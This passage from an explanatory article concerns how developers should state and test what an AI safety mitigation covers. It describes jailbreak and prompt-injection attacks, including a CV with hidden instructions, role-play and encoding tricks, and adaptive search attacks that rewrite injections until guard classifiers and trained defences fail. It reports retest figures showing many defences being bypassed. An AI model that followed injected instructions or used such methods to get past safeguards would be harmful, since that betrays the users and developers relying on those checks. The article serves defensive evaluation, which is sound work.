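# Stating what an AI safety mitigation covers, and testing it beyond that limit

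## What a safety mitigation covers, and what a single robustness number hides

A safety mitigation is any measure meant to stop an AI model from causing a given harm. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use mitigations to keep a model from, for example, explaining how to make a weapon or emailing a user's private files to a stranger. Other people try to get around these mitigations, some to do harm and some to find weaknesses before they are exploited. Test results often reach the public as a single figure, such as the claim that a filter blocks 95% of attacks. That figure depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried. A mitigation can stop nearly all attacks of the kinds its designers had in mind and still let most others through, and readers can't tell this from the single figure. One remedy is for the developer to write down what the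 mitigation covers, test it both within and beyond that limit, and publish the two results separately.

### Attacks and mitigations

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The user typically wraps the request in extra text, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same extra text works for many different requests, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few.

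In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model will read while doing the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The attack can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no built-in separation between them.

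A model that refuses a jailbreak has responded correctly. Under prompt injection, however, the user has asked for something legitimate, so a model that drops the whole task has also failed, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*.

Three kinds of mitigation come up most often. In refusal training, developers train the model itself on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines, for example, to give a recipe for a nerve agent. A guard classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal activity, that flags harmful inputs or outputs. For example, it can read the nerve-agent request and block it before the chatbot answers. System design limits what a model can do once someone has fooled it. For example, developers can give an assistant no tool for moving money if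 it reads email from strangers.

Other measures in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and controlling who gets access to the model. Developers usually combine several measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists model alignment, sandboxing (running the model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

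These measures differ in what they can cover. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Leaving out the payment tool stops the assistant from making payments however an instruction is worded, but it covers only that harm. An email could still get the assistant to write a false summary.

### What the rates count

The attack success rate is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals that the attack achieves. The choice between attempts and goals can change the figure greatly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time. Per attempt, the rate is 1%. If the tester collects 392 answers to the request, as one earlier study did, and counts the goal as met when any of them is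 harmful, the chance of success for the same model and request becomes 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

A recent public contest shows the same effect. In November 2026, people competed to get past the safeguards of AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, yet 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

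Testers also have to decide whether each answer is harmful, and they often use another model as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. Using a judge model that classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly can still produce measured failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

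The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a mitigation wrongly blocks. It has to be reported with the attack success rate, since a filter that blocks everything stops every attack but is useless. CNAS notes that Anthropic tuned the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences and found that many successful prompt injections looked so ordinary that a filter could not catch them without a much higher false-positive rate.

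### How one number conceals two

A coverage claim is a developer's statement of which harms and attacks a mitigation works against, in what settings, at what levels of attacker access and effort, and how well. The coverage boundary separates what the claim includes from everything else. An inside test uses attacks and settings that the claim includes, while an outside test uses attacks or settings that the claim excludes or does not mention.

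A developer can define part of what a mitigation covers by naming attack families, which are groups of attacks that work by the same mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, including impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding, in which the attacker disguises the text of the request. For example, the developer of a hypothetical product, Filter A, claims that it stops impersonation and persuasion. Filter A blocks 98% of attacks from those two families and 40% of all others.

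A tester assembles 1,000 attacks, 950 from inside the claim and 50 from outside it. Filter A blocks 931 of the first group and 20 of the second. That makes 951 out of 1,000, and the announcement reads "95.1% of attacks blocked". An attacker who uses only outside attacks faces a filter that stops 40% of them. In general:

headline = w × inside rate + (1 − w) × outside rate

Here w is the share of inside attacks in the test set, and each rate is the share of attacks blocked. The tester sets w by choosing the test attacks, and an attacker has no reason to keep to the same mix.

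A reader needs w and one of the two rates to work out the other from the headline score. A filter that blocked every inside attack and only 2% of outside ones would also score 95.1% on this test set. The choice of w can also decide which of two products looks better. Suppose a rival, Filter B, has the same claim and blocks 92% of inside attacks and 70% of outside ones.

| Share of inside attacks in the test set (w) | Filter A blocks | Filter B blocks |
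|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| 0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |

Filter A does better when inside attacks make up more than five sixths of the test set. Below that share, Filter B does better, even though neither filter has changed.

The headline score is also a poor guide for developers. Doubling Filter A's rate outside its coverage, from 40% to 80%, would raise its score on the original test set by 2 points. Raising its rate inside its coverage from 98% to 100% would add 1.9 points. A team trying to improve the headline score therefore has almost as much to gain from small improvements where the filter already works as from fixing the much larger weakness.

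Published safety scores involve choices of this sort. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that merges five evaluations into one number per model. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The company chose the evaluations and the weights. It also states that the index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Readers can therefore see what a high score does not cover, which they can't do with most single-number scores.

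The weighted average is useful if the test set matches the attacks a company actually receives, because it then estimates what share of them the filter will stop this month. Nasr and colleagues, who are harsh critics of filters in general, grant that filters block some unsophisticated attacks. But the estimate can become outdated, because the mix of attacks can shift once people learn which ones fail.

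*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of guard systems, defines the attacker's problem as a search over all possible prompts for the one most likely to draw a harmful answer. By that standard, even the 40% overstates Filter A's robustness. It is an average over whichever outside attacks the tester happened to try, and an attacker who finds one that always works can keep using it.

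### Two distinctions that people confuse

A static attack does not change in response to the mitigation. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An adaptive attack is designed or revised to defeat the particular mitigation under test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a version in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. The attacking model needs no access to the target's internals, and over many rounds it can find weaknesses in the defence.

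Attacks usually succeed much more often when the attacker adapts to the defence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a guard that kept the success rate of a fixed attack close to zero but failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. He et al. tested several prompt-injection defences on one small model. The most successful static attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. However, they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and, to save cost, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases that they describe as a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may account for part of the gap.

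Either a static or an adaptive attack can fall inside or outside the boundary. The boundary depends on what the developer claimed, whereas "static" and "adaptive" describe how someone made the attack.

Static attacks that a mitigation is meant to cover are usually the easiest for it to withstand. In the reported results for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a fixed set of injections against AI agents.

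RETA, which He and colleagues built themselves, is a good example of a defence whose claimed coverage includes adaptive attacks. It trains an agent to check that its actions serve the user's task. Their threat model, meaning their assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, allows an adaptive attacker who knows how the defence works, watches what the agent does and rewrites the injection accordingly. They ran six adaptive attacks, and each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models.

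When Nasr and colleagues attacked MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo with a search that kept revising its injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Whether that counts as an inside failure depends on the wording of the claim. It does if the developer promised to protect agents against prompt injection by any method, but not if the developer promised only to stop a fixed list of known injections, which few customers would value much.

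A static attack, which isn't adapted to the filter being tested, can also fall outside the boundary. Suppose a tester copies a list of encoded requests from a public collection and sends them to Filter A, whose claim covers impersonation and persuasion. The filter may fail simply because its developers never prepared it for encoded text. Similarly, a fixed list of requests for help with fraud would fall outside the boundary of a filter whose claim covers only weapons.

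An adaptive attack lies outside the boundary when it relies on something the claim rules out. Under RETA's threat model, the attacker can write anything into the data the agent retrieves but cannot change the user's task, the model or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Suppose a dishonest employee can edit the system prompt and keeps rewording it until the agent makes a forbidden payment. That attack is adaptive, but its success would not contradict what He and colleagues claim. A company whose staff can edit the prompt without checks would still need some other protection.

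## How often headline numbers rest on attacks the defence was built for

No one appears to have counted how often published robustness figures rest only on attacks the defence was built for. The best evidence comes from four studies in which researchers attacked existing defences with methods adapted to each one. Together they report 32 retests of about 21 defences, several of which appear more than once. All 21 did worse in at least one retest than earlier tests or fixed attacks had suggested. The defences are not a random sample, though, and two other designs have held up under adaptive attack.

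The nearest thing to a full survey is *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026). They searched for work from 2022 to August 2026 and classified 63 jailbreak defences, but their main findings do not include what share of these had been tested with adaptive attacks. They also ran 16 defences against nine jailbreak methods, using 50 harmful requests. The results show how much a figure can depend on the choice of attack. One defence, which puts examples of refusals into the prompt, stopped every request under three of the methods, so a developer who had tried only those could have reported complete protection. Under a fourth method 46% of requests got through, and under a fifth 66% did.

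### Twelve well-known defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues released the largest of the four retests in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2026. They chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, not to represent the field statistically. Two of the authors had a hand in defences on the list: Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the description of Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. The twelve fall into four groups:

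- Prompting defences change the text that surrounds untrusted material. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that an automated search has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model from examples of attacks.
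- The filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are guard classifiers.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again.

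According to Nasr and colleagues, developers had usually tested such defences with either a fixed collection of attack prompts from earlier work or a general-purpose automated attack that had a small computing budget and wasn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues cite eight works that used fixed collections, including xAI's safety report on its Grok 4 model, but don't say how many works they checked. The developers of most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

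For the retest, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. In their search attack, one language model wrote candidate injections, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the first used the scores to write better ones. They allowed up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In a second attack, they trained the attacking model by trial and error and gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

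The table gives the share of scenarios or harmful requests in which the attack succeeded. The 2% for MetaSecAlign and the result for Data Sentinel come from the original developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack figures themselves, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. A dash marks an earlier figure that they show only in a chart.

| Defence | Group | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
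|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Near zero | Over 80% |
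| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

The two figures for Data Sentinel measure different things. Its developers reported the share of attacks the detector missed. The 80% measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about as high as with no defence.

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the number of tries. The fixed attack had one attempt at each scenario, while the search could make hundreds. The search rarely used that many, and against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries.

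A defence's score also depends on the underlying model. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but that figure comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which already resists most fixed injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, with or without a defence. A developer who tested a new filter on GPT-5 Mini with those injections would have measured a perfect score even if the filter did nothing.

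The search attack, by contrast, succeeded in 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting, so both defences gave some protection on that model. But PIGuard also made the agent less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote injections by hand, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and tried again. The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

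The success rates per attempt were much lower. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so MELON made success much harder but did not prevent it. PromptGuard showed no such benefit. On five of the six models in its challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it.

Researchers had seen this pattern before in image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the software mislabels it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such pictures. Anish Athalye and colleagues broke more defences in 2018, as did Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. Nasr and colleagues say that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at top conferences. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures did not help for long. Searching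 for new attacks during training made classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the range of attacks that the search covered.

### Three more sets of retests

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined what developers had tested as well as how their defences performed. They name six defences whose developers largely or wholly left out adaptive attacks: SecAlign, Instruction Hierarchy, Attention Tracker, PromptGuard, a filter that flags improbable text, and a classifier that uses numerical summaries of text. They don't say how many papers they examined, so we can't calculate a percentage.

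Researchers retested five defences. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, had done very well in their developers' tests against a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to adjust the injected text piece by piece. The attack had scored 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the model performs the attacker's task. But the developers had mostly used a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

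Jia and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with varied user and injected tasks. Without adaptation to the defences, the attack scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on two benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Adapting it raised the scores to 1.00 on both benchmarks for StruQ, and to 0.46 and 0.88 for SecAlign. The tests were small, with 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other, but the differences are large. Most of the attack's success against StruQ came from changing the injected instruction, before anyone adapted the attack to the defence.

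Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to prioritise its developer's instructions over text from other sources, and OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini. A fixed attack that combines several well-known hand-written tricks scored 0.68 and 0.75 against that model.

The other two defences in the study are detectors. Under a fixed attack, Attention Tracker caught every injection on one benchmark but missed 69% on the other. When Jia and colleagues adapted the attack, the detector missed up to 96% on the first benchmark and every injection on the second. The version of PromptGuard they tested missed nothing, but it flagged 89% of the clean texts on one benchmark and 84% on the other. On the first benchmark, it still scored 0.92 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks bad inputs above good ones, a score that a reader could easily take for a good result.

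Zhan, Fang and colleagues wrote in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025) that no earlier study had tested agent defences of this kind against adaptive attacks. They built eight defences from earlier proposals and tested them on 100 cases, using all eight with an agent based on Vicuna-7B and six with one based on Llama3-8B. The adaptive attack succeeded in more than half the cases for each of the 14 combinations of defence and agent.

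A fixed test can reveal little about a defence. The original injections succeeded against the undefended Llama agent in only 9% of cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% even with a defence in place. One fine-tuned detector flagged 61 of the 100 original injections on each agent, but only 1 of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10 on the Llama agent.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the agent, the defence and the prompts. Few outsiders would have such access to a commercial product, although they could have it to a defence built on openly available models. Three of the eight defences only changed the wording or layout of the prompt, and the people who first suggested them may never have meant them to withstand such an attacker.

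The most recent comparison is the June 2026 study by He and colleagues. The seven defences they tested are all among Nasr and colleagues' twelve, so the study adds a second measurement but no new defences. The researchers also developed RETA, which gives them a reason to make rival defences look weak. The table gives their results on one small model, Qwen3-4B, as the share of attacked cases in which the agent carried out the injected task. The averages cover five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones.

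| Defence | Fixed, average | Adaptive, average | Fixed, highest | Adaptive, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
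| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on a smaller, more vulnerable set of cases, which could have inflated every adaptive figure. As a rough check, the first row shows that the average success rate with no defence was almost the same in both sets of tests, so the choice of cases alone probably doesn't explain why PIGuard's average rose tenfold. Compared with having no defence, PIGuard let through about a tenth as many injections under fixed attacks but slightly more under adaptive attacks.

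The average attack success rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching hardly changed between fixed and adaptive attacks. Sandwiching roughly halved the success rate in both kinds of test, and Spotlighting did little in either. The fixed-attack figures were most misleading for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, the three defences where they were lowest. Their averages were all below 4% and rose by between three and a half and ten times under adaptive attacks. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the highest adaptive figure exceeded the highest fixed figure for six of the seven defences, and both were 10% for the seventh, Sandwiching.

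The studies found changes in the same direction but of different sizes. The most successful adaptive attack on MetaSecAlign had a 25% success rate on Qwen3-4B in He and colleagues' tests, against 96% on a 70-billion-parameter model in Nasr and colleagues' tests. He and colleagues allowed their version of the search 200 queries per case instead of 800. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Nasr and colleagues found that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The models and the choice of cases also differ.

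### Whether the successful attacks fell inside the original claims

For nine of the retested defences, the retesters describe the original tests or assumptions clearly enough to judge whether the developer's claim covered the successful attack.

| Defence | What the developers tested or assumed | What succeeded | Inside or outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Sentinel | Adaptive attacks on a named benchmark | A stronger adaptive attack on tasks from the same benchmark | Inside |
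| StruQ | Gradient-based attacks | The same kind of attack with varied instructions | Inside |
| SecAlign | Gradient-based attacks | The same kind of attack with varied instructions | Inside |
| Instruction Hierarchy | Hand-written injections | A hand-written injection | Inside |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording breaks up machine-optimised text | Optimised text that survives rewording | Inside |
| MELON | The attacker does not know the hidden task | Attacks without that knowledge (76%) and with it (95%) | Both |
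| MetaSecAlign | A fixed set of injections | Injections that a search kept revising | Outside |
| Attention Tracker | Some existing attacks | Attacks adapted to the detector | Outside |
| Perplexity filtering | Attack text looks like nonsense | Fluent attack text | Outside |

Six of the nine defences therefore failed against a kind of attack that their own claims appear to cover. Data Sentinel is the clearest case. Its developers trained it to resist adaptive attacks and reported that it did, but the adaptive attacks they tested were too weak. Nasr and colleagues broke it with stronger ones, following the developers' protocol and using two tasks from their test suite.

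StruQ and SecAlign failed for a different reason. Their developers tested them with a demanding attack method but gave the attacker a very narrow goal, which was to make the model print one phrase. The results supported a claim to prevent that, but not the far broader claim to stop prompt injection.

A single assumption can determine whether an attack is one the defence was meant to cover. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of how MELON works, the rate rose to 95%. A developer could fairly say that the second attack broke the defence's assumption of secrecy, but the first attack did not.

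The remaining defences are harder to classify. For RPO, for example, the retesters say which benchmarks the developers used but not what limits the developers stated. If a filter's developer reported only fixed tests, an adaptive attack on it would usually be an outside test. But customers who had read that the filter blocks prompt injection might reasonably have expected it to pass.

### What share of all defences this could represent

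Researchers chose the 21 defences because they were well known, easy to run or convenient examples of a technique. A researcher who attacks a defence and fails also has less to publish, which probably keeps some robust defences out of the count. The 21 therefore can't be treated as a random sample of the literature. If they could, and all 21 had done worse under retest, a standard calculation would show with 95% confidence that at least 87% of defences in the literature would do worse too (0.05 to the power 1/21 is about 0.87).

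The 21 defences are also similar. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, and the rest were tested against prompt injection. Almost all work by getting a model to recognise or resist malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because most of their attacks could not have worked on those designs. They add that such designs suit only some tasks.

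Designs that enforce rules outside the model are the main reason to doubt that the 87% applies everywhere. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compared seven such designs and found that most of their headline security figures also came from fixed benchmarks. They then retested one, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions before the call runs. Its developers had reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In the retest, on a small model, Progent cut fixed-attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

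That is one attack template on one weak model, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger, computer-optimised attack might do better. But a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test concerned leaked secrets, so it provides little evidence about harms that a simple check on the reply can't detect.

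Even a figure from an adaptive test needs careful interpretation, because adaptive attacks vary widely in strength. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reuses the number and choice of scenarios from Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. An attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios, so a developer who had used only that toolkit could truthfully have reported a success rate of 2.5% under adaptive attack. The study's own attack succeeded in 6 within 25 queries to the defending model. The study also found that defences held up less well as the attacking model became more capable, and that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare because few researchers release versions that others can run.

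The evidence supports a fairly confident estimate only for well-known prompt-injection defences, published up to 2025, that depend on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. Most of their headline numbers probably came from fixed attacks or from general-purpose ones that nobody had adapted to the defence, and most overstated the protection against a determined attacker. The two retests of jailbreak defences are too few to support an estimate. Reliance on fixed tests also seems common for rules enforced outside the model, but Progent's result shows that a number from a narrow test can still be about right.

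## Writing a coverage claim that can be tested

For 12 of the 21 retested defences, the published accounts don't show whether the successful attack fell within what the developer had promised. Developers can prevent this doubt by writing the coverage claim before testing, in enough detail that a bad result would clearly contradict it.

### What goes into the claim

A claim starts with the exact version of the mitigation, the model it protects and the settings of both. The retests of Spotlighting showed that the same defence can look weak on one model and perfect on another, so a result means little until the developer names the model. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, applies the same principle to ordinary software. An operating system can be configured in many ways, some of them insecure, so its evaluation covers only the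 configurations that its instructions allow.

The next part of the claim is a written definition of the harms it covers, with sample requests that testers can supplement with their own. A label such as "dangerous content" would leave testers guessing what counts, and a fixed list of forbidden requests would encourage the developer to train on the list.

The developer can define the covered attacks by mechanism (all uses of impersonation), by a published list of prompts, or by the channel they arrive through (any text on a web page that the model reads). A list is easy to check but soon goes out of date. Defining attacks by channel is much broader because it includes methods that nobody has invented yet. It suits tool restrictions better than filters, because tool restrictions work however an instruction is worded.

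The attacker might have an ordinary account, a programmer's account with extra settings, or a copy of the model itself. Attackers with the same access can also differ in what they know about the defence. MELON did worse against an attacker who knew how it worked, so a claim about such a defence is ambiguous if the developer doesn't specify what the attacker knows.

Effort can mean attempts, hours, money or computing power. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument for releasing a model, measures effort by the time people would need to find holes in the safeguards, then considers whether that much work would deter them. Time is probably the better measure for amateurs, who are likely to give up after a few evenings. For automated attacks, the number of attempts is more informative and easier to count.

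Limits on language, medium, length and number of turns are easy to forget, because testers often work with short typed messages in English while the product also accepts photographs, other languages and long conversations. Conversation length matters because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) built a monitor that adds up signs of harm across turns, but it missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

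The developer must also define success in the claim by stating who judges the answers, how helpful an answer must be to count as harmful, and whether the success rate is measured per attempt or per goal.

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless requests the testers send. A weapons filter that never blocks a cake recipe may still block chemistry students' questions, so the sample should include harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms cause needless human checks and can lead a company to abandon a detector.

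Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. *Comparing certificates*, a page from the sec-certs database of Common Criteria certificates, lists a server product's certificate with a two-year term, from July 2024 to July 2026. Two years would be too long for most language models, whose developers replace them within months. Any change to the model, the mitigation or the settings should also end the claim.

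### The general form

Let A be the class of attacks, including the attacker's access and the permitted languages and lengths. Let G be the set of harmful goals and B the budget for each goal. The developer then claims that:

- for every attack in A, P(success on a goal from G within budget B) ≤ ε
- P(the mitigation blocks a harmless request) ≤ α

The developer adds the level of confidence, such as 95%, with which the tests support each limit.

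A claim that holds "for every attack" is much stricter than a claim about the average. It must hold for the worst attack in the class, so a developer can't offset one method that always works with twenty that never do. An attack here means a whole strategy, so if a person or another model revises a prompt twenty times in response to the filter, that counts as one attack that uses twenty attempts.

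The confidence level determines how large the test must be. Suppose ε is 5% and testers attack 59 randomly chosen goals without success. If the attack really succeeded on 5% of goals or more, the chance of that result would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The developer can therefore state the limit with 95% confidence. If one attack succeeds, the same statement requires 93 goals, and if two succeed, it requires 124. To support a false-positive limit of 1% at the same confidence level, testers need 299 harmless requests with none blocked, or a larger sample if the filter blocks some.

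These calculations account for chance in which goals were sampled, but not in which attacks were tried. Testers can't try every attack in A, so they can report only that the attacks they used stayed within ε. A single attack from A that exceeds ε refutes the claim.

### Rewriting "blocks 95% of jailbreaks"

The hypothetical Filter A blocks 98% of the impersonation and persuasion attacks that its developer says it covers, and its advertisement reads "blocks 95% of jailbreaks". The advertisement doesn't state how many attempts an attacker gets. If each covered attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker has a 4% chance of reaching a goal in two attempts and a 33% chance in 20 (1 − 0.98²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since some goals are harder than others, but more attempts still raise the chance of success.

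Suppose the developer tests 200 goals with 20 attempts at each, and attackers achieve 66 of them. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 39%. A full claim could then look like this:

| Part | Claim for Filter A |
|---|---|
| System | Filter A 2.3, checking all inputs and outputs of Chatbot C 5.1 on default settings |
| Harms | Help with making chemical or biological weapons, as defined in a published annex with 30 sample requests |
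| Attack families | Impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and combinations of these |
| Access and knowledge | An ordinary account; the attacker knows how the filter works but can't edit the system prompt |
| Effort | 20 attempts per goal |
| Form of input | Typed English, up to 2,000 words per message and 10 turns per conversation |
| Success | A chemist or biologist, using a published scale, judges that an answer gives real help; the rate counts goals |
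| Limit on success | At most 40% of goals, with 95% confidence |
| False positives | At most 1% of harmless chemistry and biology questions blocked, with 95% confidence |
| Excluded | Encoded text, images, and attackers who can edit the system prompt |
| Expiry | Six months from signature, or any change to the filter, chatbot or settings |

Most marketing departments would prefer "95% blocked" to "at most 40% of goals achieved", though the same filter could justify both. A company that buys Filter A would learn from the longer version that it also needs a way to stop people from making 20 attempts, such as suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

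### Deciding whether an attack is inside

The table includes role-play attacks in English and excludes encoded requests. It addresses requests in Portuguese only implicitly, by limiting the claim to English, and doesn't mention spoken messages at all. Customers should treat unmentioned cases as not covered, because the developer has offered no evidence about them.

Excluded and unmentioned cases still call for different responses. Customers should find other protection against an excluded attack, since it is a known weakness. When a tester finds an attack that the claim doesn't mention, the developer may have overlooked it, and should list it as either covered or excluded in the next version.

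To check whether a coverage claim is clear enough, the developer can give it to two people who did not write it, along with a set of new attacks. Each person independently decides which attacks the claim covers. If the wording is clear, they should agree. The developer can do this before any security testing because the reviewers don't need access to the model.

Suppose two reviewers sort 50 attacks as inside or outside the claimed coverage and agree on 46 of them, or 92%. If each puts 80% of the attacks inside, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Their agreement beyond chance is then (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 75% of the maximum possible. The four disputed attacks are more useful to the developer than this score, because they show which words in the claim need rewriting.

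Many disputes about coverage are likely to involve attacks that combine families. For example, an attacker who hides an encoded request in a role-play combines a covered family with an excluded one. Filter A's claim includes only combinations of its two covered families, so it doesn't cover this attack. If the claim didn't specify which combinations it includes, two careful readers could easily disagree about whether the attack was covered.

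Reviewers should also be able to tell whether a claim covers an attack without running the attack. A claim to stop "all unsophisticated jailbreaks" fails this requirement if the developer can call any successful attack sophisticated. Some mathematical conditions have a similar weakness. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the answers. Its guarantee applies to prompts that stop working once at least a certain number of characters change, and nobody can tell by reading a prompt whether it meets that condition.

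### How other fields state their limits

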